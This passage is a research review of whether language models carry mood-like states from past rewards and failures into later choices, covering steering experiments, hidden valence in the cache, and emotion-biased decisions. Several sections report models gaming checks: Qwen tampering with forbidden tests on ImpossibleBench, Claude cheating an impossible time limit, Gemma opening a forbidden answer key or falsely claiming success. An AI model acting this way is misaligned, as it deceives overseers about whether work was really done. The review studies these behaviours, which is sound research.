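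Earlier ratings affect later ones. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate, from −50 to 50, how it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12. They fitted a curve in which the strength of the rating grows with the amount raised to the power ρ. The table shows the results for GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, the two models they tested in every condition. The last column, calculated from ρ, shows how much stronger the rating for £10 would be than for £1.

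| What the prompt contained | ρ | Strength of £10 rating relative to £1 |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 0.16–0.20 | 1.4–1.6 times |
| One outcome and the model's earlier answers | 0.34–0.56 | 2.2–3.6 times |
| All the outcomes together | 0.87–0.98 | 7.4–9.5 times |

The model's earlier answers in this experiment included choices between gambles as well as ratings. In a second experiment, about share prices, its earlier answers were all ratings, and ρ still rose from 0.26–0.43 to 0.52–0.68. Marks and Vollberg asked about imagined outcomes one at a time, so they didn't test whether earlier ratings explain the high γ in GPT-4.1. One could test this by copying a session at many points and asking each copy for a single rating. If γ stayed high with no earlier ratings in the context, the outcomes themselves would have to be the cause.

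It is also unclear whether these ratings have much to do with what models choose. Marks and Vollberg had models rate outcomes one at a time, and eight of the nine models that had been through post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) rated gains more strongly than equal losses. This asymmetry largely disappeared when the models made choices. A model's own ratings were not reliably better at predicting its choices than the amounts of money alone. Wang and colleagues also modelled choices, but without a term for past outcomes, so their analysis can't show whether a language model gambled differently after an unhappy stretch.

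The link could be stronger in larger models. *AI Wellbeing* reports that several independent measures of what is good or bad for a model agree more closely as models get larger. But this agreement doesn't show that a series of bad experiences changes a model's later decisions.

### Directions for reward and punishment

A model could write a rating from the visible record without any lasting internal change. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, looked for a signal in models' activations. They used reinforcement learning to train language models in a maze made of emoji chosen for their lack of emotional associations. Moving onto a triangular ruler earned a reward, moving onto a card index brought a punishment, and a receipt marked the ordinary path.

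After training, the researchers recorded each model's internal activity on moves that led to each emoji. They computed a reward direction by averaging the activity for rewarded moves and subtracting the average for punished and ordinary moves. They computed a punishment direction in the same way. The two directions were nearly opposite, as they would be if the model represented rewarded and punished moves at opposite ends of a single scale.

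Part of this opposition comes from the method. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Even if the model represented the three kinds of move as equally different from one another, this subtraction would give a cosine of −0.5. But Han says in a discussion of the LessWrong summary of *How's it going?* that the opposition remained when the researchers subtracted only the ordinary moves. With that subtraction, three equally different groups would give a cosine of +0.5, so the ordinary moves must lie roughly between the other two.

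An outside replication, *functional-wellbeing* by davidafrica on Hugging Face, found the same thing in one model family but not in another. In the later layers of Qwen3-14B, the cosine was −0.86, compared with +0.15 a quarter of the way through the same training. In Qwen3-4B it was −0.54, close to what the method would give for three equally different groups. In Llama 3.1 8B it was +0.09, but that model had not mastered the maze. With one run per model at these settings, it isn't clear whether Llama lacks the scale or never learned which moves were good.

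Han and colleagues then steered models along these directions in tasks unrelated to mazes. The punishment direction made the models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more requests and backtrack excessively, abandoning a line of reasoning to start again. The reward direction had the opposite effects. Without steering, activity along the reward direction was higher for correct answers to maths and general-knowledge questions than for wrong ones. This held even among answers given with similar confidence, so the directions seem to track more than confidence.

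The effects did not depend on the maze training. When the researchers added a trained model's directions to the original model, which had no maze training, its self-descriptions, confidence, backtracking and refusals changed in the same way. The effects also appeared in models that had only learned to predict text. Directions extracted from the original model's own activity in the maze had little of this structure, because the emoji didn't yet mean anything to it. Training therefore seems to have connected the emoji to a scale the model already had, which Han and colleagues call a functional welfare axis. They interpret it as tracking whether a model is succeeding or failing at its goals, and do not claim that the model experiences anything.

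The results held when the researchers swapped the rewarded and punished emoji, and across different model families, sizes and training algorithms. They also largely held when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training, which uses examples of correct answers. The scale may therefore have more to do with success and failure at a goal than with reward itself.

These experiments are the best evidence so far that a global shift could happen in language models, because steering along a single internal direction that responds to success in one task can change confidence and refusals in others. But the rewards in the maze changed the models' weights, and the experimenters chose how strongly to steer. A series of poor rewards in the context might move activity along this direction much less, or not at all.

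Suppressing the signal could also do harm, because a model needs to detect when it is failing. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* proposes an experiment in which researchers would steer a model with the punishment direction, then test whether beliefs they had trained into it could stop the harmful behaviour without damaging its ability to monitor its goals.

### Being on the right track

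*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) started from rewards in the context, which is closer to the situation of a model with fixed weights. It used 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and gets +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the conversations in the style of Qwen3-8B, the model under study. The player works out the rule at a random point between the second and sixth paragraphs, and after that its first attempt always satisfies the rule.

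The researchers took the paragraph that followed this discovery, averaged Qwen's activity over the words after the player had satisfied the rule, and subtracted the average over the words before. For the dash rule, this is the average activity after the dash minus the average activity before it. They call the result the value axis, because in reinforcement learning the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from that point on.

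The axis also worked for 25 new rules. In the best layers, a randomly chosen word from after the point where the rule was satisfied scored higher than one from before that point more than 95% of the time. But a direction that tracked only a word's position in the paragraph would also do well, since the words after that point always come later.

Results in other tasks are better evidence. On problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, activity along the axis was higher when Qwen judged its answer to be correct. It dropped sharply just before Qwen backtracked with a word such as "Wait". Steering towards high value made Qwen backtrack less and say more often that its partial solution would succeed. Under the same steering, Qwen answered "yes" less often when asked whether the solution would be incorrect, so the steering wasn't just making "yes" more likely. In programming problems,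 steering towards high value led to shorter code with fewer explanatory comments, while steering towards low value led to longer code with rambling comments.

The axis measures more than the chance of success. Jiang and colleagues compared correct programs with altered versions and found that replacing the variable names with single letters lowered the value more clearly than inserting bugs did, even though the renamed programs still work. The axis therefore probably also responds to how conventional the code looks, which usually goes along with quality but isn't the same thing.

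Their experiment most relevant to carry-over used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. They trained 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. The preferred word had the highest value in its list 21% of the time before training, about what chance would give, and 36% of the time afterwards. The researchers then asked 20 of these models to solve programming problems, using the preferred word in function and variable names. The models wrote fewer comments and less code than before training, while using other words made little difference. In models trained to avoid a word, using that word had the opposite effect.

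A reward for picking a word is irrelevant to whether a program needs comments, so this carry-over is unjustified. The effect matches that of steering along the value axis, although Jiang and colleagues didn't check whether blocking the axis would remove it. The effect came from training that changed the weights, and it appeared when the model used the rewarded word. Whether a list of past rewards in the context could have the same effect on a program unrelated to them is a separate question.

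### A trace that the text does not show

In a transformer, a signal can persist after the token at which it arose, even if it never affects a visible word. The model saves the keys and values it computes for each token in the KV cache, so that attention can use them later without recalculating them. Two conversations with identical words normally have identical caches, but steering during the conversation changes what the model saves.

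Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used this to separate what a model had written from what it had stored. They first built a direction from short passages about good states, such as contentment and relief, and bad ones, such as distress and dread. Whether "valence", their word for how good or bad a state is, suits such a direction is disputed. Their main test had four steps:

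1. Without any steering, the model writes about its "present experience" in two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. It visits each zone six times.
2. The researchers run the finished text through the model again and steer it only during the visits to one zone.
3. They switch the steering off and ask which zone the model would like to continue in.
4. They compare its answer with the answer it gives after processing the same text with no steering at all.

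They measured preference as log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone). On this scale, a change of 1 turns an even choice into a 73% to 27% one. The more positive the steering was, the more the model preferred that zone, and negative steering made it prefer the other. Steering along random directions had much smaller effects. The pattern was clear in five of seven open-weight models but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma 3 27B. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in all five. Most models could still repeat their first passage about a zone accurately after steering, so the change in preference wasn't simply due to damaged memory of the text.

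Steering the model while it wrote had a second, more obvious effect. Positive steering made the descriptions of a zone more cheerful, and the cheerful words made the model more likely to choose that zone, even when the researchers reprocessed the text without steering. This effect may matter more in ordinary use, because a model that writes gloomy remarks after a series of failures will have those remarks in its context when it makes its next decision.

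The experiment closely parallels the wheel-of-fortune experiment, in which people with unstable moods later preferred the slot machines they had played in a good mood. In both cases, a state unrelated to an option changed the preference for it. However, Berg and Kaiser measured the difference between two zones, so their design could not have detected a global shift that raised or lowered the model's valuation of both zones equally. Their main result is therefore evidence of a change in how the model values one option.

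The states also did not come from rewards, since no zone gave any. The researchers set the maximum steering strength separately for each model, at the highest level that still left its writing coherent. The result shows that a stored state of this kind can change a choice, but it does not show that winning or losing produces a state strong enough to do so.

Preference training seems to connect the state to the choice. Berg and Kaiser repeated the test on versions of OLMo 2 32B saved at successive stages of training. The effect was nearly absent in the version that had only learned to predict text, and most of it appeared during direct preference optimisation. The direction hardly changed between stages. As in Han and colleagues' work, training seems to have given a new use to something the model already represented.

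### The latest outcome or a running total

A long losing run can have a greater effect than a single loss only if the signal combines several outcomes. Han and colleagues' directions come from moves that each lead to one good or bad emoji, and the questions on which the directions track correct answers are separate from one another. When a reader of the LessWrong summary asked whether the directions also track the total reward over a path through the maze, Han didn't know, but expected them to separate paths with high totals from paths with low ones.

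The value axis is unlikely to track a running total of past rewards because of how Jiang and colleagues built it. The words before and after the player satisfies the rule are in the same paragraph, so the same series of +1s and −1s precedes both. A signal that only added up those rewards would be the same in both places, and the subtraction would remove it. The remaining signal should be closer to the expected success of the current attempt.

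A player's average reward so far can be very different from the reward it can expect next. Suppose the player fails eight times, then finds the rule and gets its first +1. Its average reward is −7/9, or about −0.78, but it can expect close to +1 on the next attempt. A signal that tracked average reward would still be low, while one that tracked expected success would be high. A good learner needs to track expected success in this game, because the early failures no longer help predict the next attempt.

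The subtraction could have hidden some trace of earlier failures along the axis. The conversations can be used to check this, because players discovered the rule at different points and so had failed different numbers of times. If players knew the rule equally well but activity along the axis in the next paragraph was lower after many failures than after few, the earlier failures would still be having an effect that was no longer justified.

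Berg and Kaiser found a larger effect when they steered the model during more of its visits to a zone, and also when they steered it more strongly. When they kept the total amount of steering fixed, one strong exposure tended to have a larger effect than several weak ones. So the trace builds up, but not in proportion to the total amount of steering. In the happiness equation, by contrast, ten surprises of 1 point have the same effect as one surprise of 10 points, if we ignore fading.

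This kind of build-up can occur without a stored mood that the model updates after each event, because the cache keeps a separate record for every token and attention can combine these records when the model makes its choice. Separate records also make it easier to keep the effects of different events apart than in Eldar and Niv's model, which uses a single number, *m*. The effects can still persist, though. Berg and Kaiser cite work by Sauers and colleagues in which brief steering left signs of emotion in a model's activity hundreds of tokens later.

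### Whose success and failure

A signal of how well things are going could be about the model itself, or it could describe anything in the text, as when a reader notices that a story is sad. Some internal signals seem to concern the model's own prospects. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before it began to answer a problem to predict whether it would succeed. Using competition problems with success rates for both people and models, they found that the models represented how hard a problem was for them, which differed from how hard it was for people. The difference grew when the models used extended reasoning. This signal can't be a response to past rewards, because the model had not yet attempted anything, but it shows that models hold information about their own chances of success.

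The value axis also seems to concern Qwen's own work. In the experiment with preferred words, a preferred word's value rose when the word appeared in Qwen's reply, but not when it appeared in the user's list of options. Steering to raise an option's value in that list didn't make Qwen choose it more often either. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the axis reflects the assistant's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable a word is.

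That confidence was also specific to the kind of task. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen on a set of school maths problems or on science questions, the value of correct answers rose on new questions from the same set, but not on a harder maths test that wasn't part of the training. A general increase in optimism would have raised both, so in this case the signal behaved like sensible learning.

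The state that Berg and Kaiser induced was much less specific to the model itself. In one version, the text described someone called Maya visiting the zones, and they steered the model only while it processed those descriptions. The model's own choice of zone then shifted about as much as when the visits were its own, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 across three models. When the model's visits and Maya's appeared in the same conversation, steering during the model's visits had somewhat more effect on its own choice, and steering during Maya's had more effect on its prediction of her choice. But steering changed its prediction for Sam, who had never visited either zone and had no basis for a preference, at least as much as it changed the model's own choice.

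The simplest interpretation, which Berg and Kaiser favour, is that the model treats the state as a property of the zone. It stores something like "this is a good place" and applies it to whoever is choosing. On this interpretation, the model has learned something false about one option, which gives little reason to expect a bad experience in one zone to make it more pessimistic about a different task.

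OLMo's behaviour in a last experiment looks more like a response to its own condition. Berg and Kaiser gave it a tool that would cancel an unexplained "adjustment" to its internal activity. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 21% under weaker negative steering, about 7% under steering in random directions, and 4% to 5% under positive steering. In one conversation it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences, and cancelled the adjustment in the same turn.

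This is clear evidence that negative steering makes the model more likely to use the tool, but the model may not be trying to escape a state. The steering was active while the model decided, and its direction was built partly from passages about distress and frustration, so it could directly favour words and actions related to stopping or fixing something. The model could also see the gloomier text it had written on earlier turns. Repeating the test with the steering off when the model decides and the visible text held fixed, as in the zone experiment, would show whether the stored state is enough by itself to increase tool use.

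## Repeated failure within one task

In most of the steering experiments above, researchers set the strength of the failure signal. A model that keeps failing a programming task gets such a signal from its own results. It can then keep trying, admit that it is stuck, or turn to reward hacking, which means scoring well by cheating the measure instead of doing the work.

A model can cheat more after repeated failure without being biased. Suppose it values an honest pass at 1 and a cheated pass at 0.5, and each honest attempt subtracts 0.05. Another honest attempt is then worth making only while its chance of success is above 0.1. By the counting rule from the six-round example, that chance is 1/(n + 2) after *n* failures, which falls to 0.1 after eight. This model has bad values, because it treats a cheated pass as half a success, but it draws the right conclusion from its failures. Alternatively,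 failures could put a model under something like pressure and make it cheat more than its beliefs about the task justify, much as some gamblers raise their stakes to win back losses.

### Desperation in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal signs of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories, each about a character feeling one of 171 emotions. They found the "desperate" direction by averaging the model's activity over the stories about desperate characters, subtracting the average across all the emotions, and removing patterns that varied in emotionally neutral text. These directions respond to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, activity along the "afraid" direction rose as the dose became dangerous, although only a number in the prompt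 had changed.

In one programming test, Claude had to meet a time limit that no general solution could meet. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports that activity along the "desperate" direction was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and jumped when the model considered cheating. It fell once the cheating solution passed the tests. Across a set of similar tasks, steering towards "desperate" increased reward hacking, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* that steering towards "desperate" raised the rate of reward hacking from 5% to 70%.

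The change didn't always show in the model's writing. Steering away from "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters, but steering towards "desperate" sometimes increased cheating just as much while the reasoning remained composed.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words, so they follow a character's feelings while Claude writes a story. The model may therefore recompute the rise over repeated failures at each step by attending to the failures in its context.

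### A direction for a task going badly

A model might represent that its work is going badly without representing an emotion such as desperation. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built a direction for this, called task badness, in three open-weight models (Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B). Each model wrote stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano, preparing a lecture or merging code. In some stories each attempt worked roughly as expected, and in others fixes failed or broke something else. The instructions ruled out emotional language and any statement of how the task was going. None of the stories contained cheating. The direction is the average activity for stories in which the task went badly minus the average for those in which it went well, again with patterns from neutral text removed.

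To check that the direction tracked failure, the researchers showed the models a failed test followed by a sentence saying how many times the fix had failed and how many seconds the test had taken. Activity along the direction rose with the number of failures up to about ten, then levelled off. Increasing the number of seconds had no comparable effect, so the direction wasn't just responding to larger numbers.

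They then recorded Qwen's activity on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict one another. The honest response is to report that no solution can pass, but Qwen often tampered with the tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers compared 48 runs in which it cheated with 48 in which it didn't, measuring task badness as a percentage of the size of the model's activity vector. Task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% over the ten turns before cheating, but by only 0.2 percentage points over a matched period in the honest runs. The two groups began to differ about five turns before the cheating.

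The rise is a better warning sign than the level. In a random pair of one cheating run and one honest run, the cheating run has the larger rise 77% of the time. An alarm set at the level at which other runs cheated would have gone off in 73% of the runs where Qwen never cheated.

After the cheating, task badness peaked at 6.5%, then fell to 0.8% by the end of the run, close to its level on solvable tasks. In honest runs, it was still 5.6% at the end. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues describe this as cheating relieving a state of pressure. A simpler explanation is that the direction tracks how the task is going, so it would fall once the tests pass.

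### Changing how often Qwen cheats

The recordings can't show that task badness causes cheating, because both could result from Qwen discovering that the tests conflict. Steering tests causation more directly. On a task where Qwen cheated in 97% of unsteered runs, subtracting the direction at 12.5% of the activity vector's size lowered the rate to 83%, and at 25% lowered it to 39%. On another task, where Qwen cheated in 41% of unsteered runs, adding the direction at the same strengths raised the rate to 75% and 87%.

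The researchers also subtracted other directions on the first task, all at the 25% strength.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Mood part of task badness | 33% |
| Remaining part of task badness | 70% |

A random direction left the cheating rate unchanged. The nostalgia direction lowered it, which suggests that some of the effect comes from disturbing the model along any meaningful direction, but the task-badness direction had a much larger effect. A combination of 53 emotion directions can reproduce part of the task-badness direction. This mood part makes up 34% of the direction's squared length, even though the stories contained no emotional language. When the researchers scaled the mood part and the remainder each up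 to full strength, the mood part reduced cheating more.

At these moderate strengths, Qwen still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Among runs that cheated, the median first cheat came at turn 45 without steering and turn 62 with the direction subtracted at 25%. The steered runs that stayed honest kept submitting fixes until they reached the submission limit. Some of the reduction in cheating may therefore be a delay, and a higher limit might have allowed more of it. Persistence isn't ideal either, since the model should say that the task can't be done.

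Stronger steering apparently eliminated cheating but made the model misread its results. At a strength of 50%, Qwen never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a test had passed right after a message that it had failed. The problem began at lower strengths. Among runs without cheating, the share of replies that pointed out the contradiction after a rejection fell from 99% at a strength of 25% to 54% at 37.5% and 10% at 50%. The cheating rate at 37.5% was 10%. Ordinary capability tests would mostly miss this problem, because on the solvable version of the task a belief that the tests have passed is usually correct. Qwen still solved that version in all 20 runs at the highest strength.

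The steering was also much stronger than any natural change. The rise before cheating was 2.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the 25% dose. If the effect were proportional to the dose, the results on the second task suggest that a rise of that size would add only about 6 percentage points to the cheating rate. This estimate is rough because the researchers steered a single layer throughout the run, while a natural change could involve many layers. Still, it is hard to conclude from these doses that task badness causes most of the cheating.

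### Weaker evidence in GPT-OSS and Gemma

In GPT-OSS, task badness also rose with the number of reported failures, but it did not distinguish runs that would end in cheating from those that would fail honestly. On a solvable programming problem with a forbidden shortcut, subtracting the task-badness direction lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%. One of the two random directions lowered it further, to 0.7%, while making the model's output three times as long and raising honest solutions to 60%. The other had no effect. The reduction from subtracting task badness is therefore weak evidence for an effect specific to that direction, since a disturbance that makes the model reason for longer can also reduce cheating.

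Gemma's results on ImpossibleBench were closer to Qwen's. Task badness was higher in runs that cheated, although the difference was smaller. Adding the direction raised cheating from 42% to 56%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 31%, or to 20% at twice the strength. Random steering had no significant effect. In a business-writing task where Gemma could copy a competitor's work, neither task badness nor desperation steering changed how often it did. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that Gemma may not have regarded this as cheating, because the instructions didn't clearly forbid it. That is plausible, but they proposed it to explain a result that didn't fit, so it needs its own test.

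### Repeating a call that just failed

A failed attempt can also change later behaviour simply because it is in the context. Agents use software tools by writing calls, which are short commands such as a request to look up a contact. After a failure, the surrounding program usually adds the call and the error message to the context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this record makes small models less likely to repeat the call, using six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The failed calls contained mistakes such as a missing argument, so they would fail every time, whereas repeating a call can be sensible if a server is briefly down.

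The record of the failed call made all six models more likely to repeat it. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. If the models always wrote their most likely next token, they would reproduce the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. This rate ranged from 43% in the smallest model to 0% in two others.

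Gumaan separated the effect of seeing the call from the effect of learning that it had failed. In one version of the context, the call was followed by a neutral message that it had been recorded. The change in the log-probability of writing the call again then splits into two parts:

log P(call | failure) − log P(call | before) = [log P(call | neutral) − log P(call | before)] + [log P(call | failure) − log P(call | neutral)]

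For the largest model, the total effect was 13.91, with 11.67 from the call's presence and 2.24 from the information that it had failed. Across the models, the call's presence accounted for 83% of the effect. In a second set of tests, on faulty programs, error messages slightly discouraged repetition, but seeing the program had a far larger effect.

Neither more informative error messages nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed most of the effect. When a 500-million-parameter model acted freely on 24 tasks, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures. With the descriptions, this fell to 16%, although with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. Deleting the failed step raised it to 80%. The model always produced its most likely output, so the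 same context led to the same mistake. None of these changes to the record of failures improved task success. Within each model family, larger models tended to copy less, so these results may not apply to today's leading models.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A model can fail at a long task even when its chance of error at each step never changes. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier errors also make later steps less reliable.

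The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so that an error carried over from an earlier total would not make a new answer count as wrong. For example, if the previous total was wrongly given as 40 and the next word was worth 7, 47 counted as correct.

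Accuracy still fell as the share of earlier errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when all earlier answers were correct, but they too got worse when the context contained errors. Removing older turns helped, which was possible because the task required only the latest total. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

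The same problem may occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues examined records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like this problem. These are rough estimates, since the researchers classified the failures by hand and an agent can repeat a mistake for many reasons.

### Copying and pressure

Copying makes a model more likely to repeat what is already in its context, whether or not it worked. This explains Gumaan's results well, because the effect largely disappeared when the failed call was removed but the report of the failure remained. Copying also fits the results of Sinha and colleagues, whose models were never told that an answer was wrong, so there was no series of reported failures to create pressure.

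Jhaveri and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then a chance to misbehave, for example by falsely claiming success or opening a forbidden answer key. Misbehaviour rose from 49% after neutral replies to 65% after rejections. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. The earlier turns showed honest attempts being rejected, with no example of opening the key, so copying is a poor explanation for the increase.

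That result can also be explained without pressure, because seven rejections are evidence that the model can't find the answer by itself, which makes the answer key more useful. Activity along the frustration and desperation directions predicted misbehaviour, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of rejections. But steering towards desperation lowered the misbehaviour rate from 45% to 41%, about the same as steering in a random direction. The steering was weak, so this is only slight evidence against a causal role for desperation.

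Qwen's steering results are the best evidence that something besides copying and sound inference is involved. At moderate steering strengths, Qwen still identified the contradiction between the tests but cheated much less. Subtracting the mood part of task badness also reduced cheating far more than subtracting the direction for an impossible task. If only beliefs about the chance of success mattered, subtracting the impossible-task direction should have had the larger effect. These experiments show that a mood-like signal can affect cheating, but the steering doses were large, so its importance in ordinary runs is uncertain.

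Copying can also prolong an emotional response that the model has already written. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) repeatedly rejected models' answers to impossible number puzzles. Average frustration in Gemma 3 27B's replies rose from 1.5 out of 10 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, but models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families scored 5 or more in fewer than 1% of runs. Versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo trained only to predict text were similar, which suggests that later training caused most of the difference between families.

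Further training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut Gemma's highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. But when the researchers gave the retrained model the beginning of an extremely frustrated reply to continue, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

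## Effects on unrelated tasks and how to test for them

A model that cheats after ten failed fixes is still dealing with the task it failed. A global shift would also change its behaviour on tasks that the failures carry no information about, such as a lottery with stated odds. Hardly any experiments give a model with fixed weights a series of good or bad rewards and then test it on an unrelated task. Most studies instead use a story or a picture to make a model sound anxious, angry or cheerful, and then measure its decisions. These studies can show that irrelevant context changes a model's choices, but not that wins and losses do.

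### Histories that contain rewards

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) assigned agents to groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. Each agent then made single decisions in which it could also keep points for itself. On 13 of 15 OpenAI models, this history made agents favour their own group more, even when the candidates were strangers identified only by a group label. In GPT-4.1-mini, the history widened the gap between what the two strangers received by about 3.5 points out of 10.

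The log includes points the agent received, so it is partly a reward history, but rewards don't seem to be necessary for the effect. In one version, Chen wrote a log of only the agent's own past gifts, with no points received, and 13 of the 15 models still favoured known members of their group by at least 4.5 points. When the log showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, favouritism reversed in all 15 models. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed. The label also connects the strangers to the agents in the log, so this is carry-over between related options rather than a global shift.

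Another of Chen's experiments seems to show a more general effect. In five scripted rounds, two members of an agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. With 13 of the 15 models, agents then kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points, even when they could have given some to a neutral third group. But betrayal involves more than losing points, and the later decisions were part of the same game.

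*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment that did change the subject, from work to politics. According to Fortune's *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork*, Imas, Hall and Nguyen ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, varying conditions such as the manager's tone, the equality of rewards and the stakes of the job, to see whether the work changed the political attitudes agents expressed. Unequal pay is a kind of reward history, but it is also a political topic, so an agent that complains about inequality afterwards may be continuing the theme or, as the researchers suggest, acting out a persona that fits its experience.

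### Anxiety, anger and gambling

The first version of *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte et al., 2023) included a bandit task, in which texts meant to induce anxiety made GPT-3.5 explore more. That model is long obsolete, and the later version of the paper left out the bandit task.

The later version used questions with no answer, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable with a phone. An answer counted as biased if it picked either person. Anxious texts made biased answers more likely than no text did, but so did neutral texts about a fact. In an analysis that adjusted for the models' scores on an anxiety questionnaire, a neutral text roughly doubled the odds of a biased answer. Without the neutral texts, the researchers could have mistaken an effect of having any text in the prompt for an effect of anxiety. Texts that produced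 higher anxiety scores also produced biased answers slightly more often (p = 0.02), which is some sign of an effect of anxiety itself. GPT-4 and Claude-1 did not follow this pattern, possibly because they had seen the questions in training.

Newer models may be harder to influence in this way. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a test in which reasoning models judged cases with balanced evidence and one sentence that invited a stereotype. Steering the models towards different emotions barely changed how much that sentence swayed them.

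*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the Iowa Gambling Task, the four-deck card game described earlier. Four open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters each imagined a scene that would provoke an emotion, without naming it, and then played 100 rounds with the scene in context. Some agents chose from a plain list of past results. Others wrote brief reasoning before each choice, or kept a short memory of lessons. On average, emotion had no significant effect on how well the models learned to prefer the good decks.

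Anger affected behaviour in particular set-ups, though not always in the same direction. With the plain list, Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier in the anger condition than in the neutral condition (p = 0.0003, small enough to remain significant after correction for more than 100 comparisons). With the same kind of list, GPT-OSS-20B settled later in the anger condition. After a bad first 20 rounds, anger also seemed to make some agents slower to move to better decks, but this was significant only in GPT-OSS-20B. None of these changes consistently led to worse decisions later.

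The lack of an average effect is weak evidence against small effects. Ho and colleagues ran each configuration 18 times. If the angry and neutral runs are treated as separate groups, a difference must be almost a full standard deviation to have an 80% chance of being detected. They matched the payoffs across conditions, which makes smaller differences somewhat easier to detect. Opposite effects in different models can also cancel out in an average. The emotional scene came before the game and stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test emotions produced by winning or losing. As a next step, Ho and colleagues suggest adding or removing emotional memories after particular wins and losses.

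### Cheerful pictures and risky investments

*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) reports the clearest effect of irrelevant context. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose six times in a row between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid $10 75% of the time and a bad one 25%. Before each choice, the model was shown a picture, such as a marriage proposal or a defeated sports team, and asked to describe the memories it brought to mind. It was told that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. After each result, the model estimated the probability *p* that the stock was good. The stock's expected payoff is 10*p* − 5 dollars, so it beats the bond only when *p* is above 0.8.

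The models bought the stock more often after cheerful pictures. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups, from most negative to most positive, and each step up raised the chance of buying by 1.68 percentage points. The headline figure of 16.8 points is ten times that slope, but the first and last groups are only nine steps apart, so about 15 points is a better estimate of the difference between them. The models' stated probabilities rose by 0.03 percentage points per step, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, people with unstable moods similarly changed their choices without changing their estimates.

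The effect seems to depend on what the model wrote about the picture. After Zheng adjusted for how positive the described memories were, the picture no longer had a significant effect. With the same picture, models bought the stock more often when they had recalled something more positive. The cheerful or gloomy text in the context could therefore explain the shift, without the model having a separate mood.

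Some pictures were more relevant to the investment choice than others. A picture of a smiling Warren Buffett might lead a model to recall good years for shares, and pictures of financial markets had the largest effect. But pictures of sport, weather and terrorism changed choices too. The effect was also not entirely limited to choices. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, before the investment choice, the pictures slightly changed the stated probability too.

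Even without pictures, the models often bought the stock when their own estimates didn't justify it. Much of the gap between their estimates and their choices is therefore a general failure to apply the payoff rule, which means irrelevant context can influence the decision. The GPT-5 models had a smaller gap, and the pictures affected them less.

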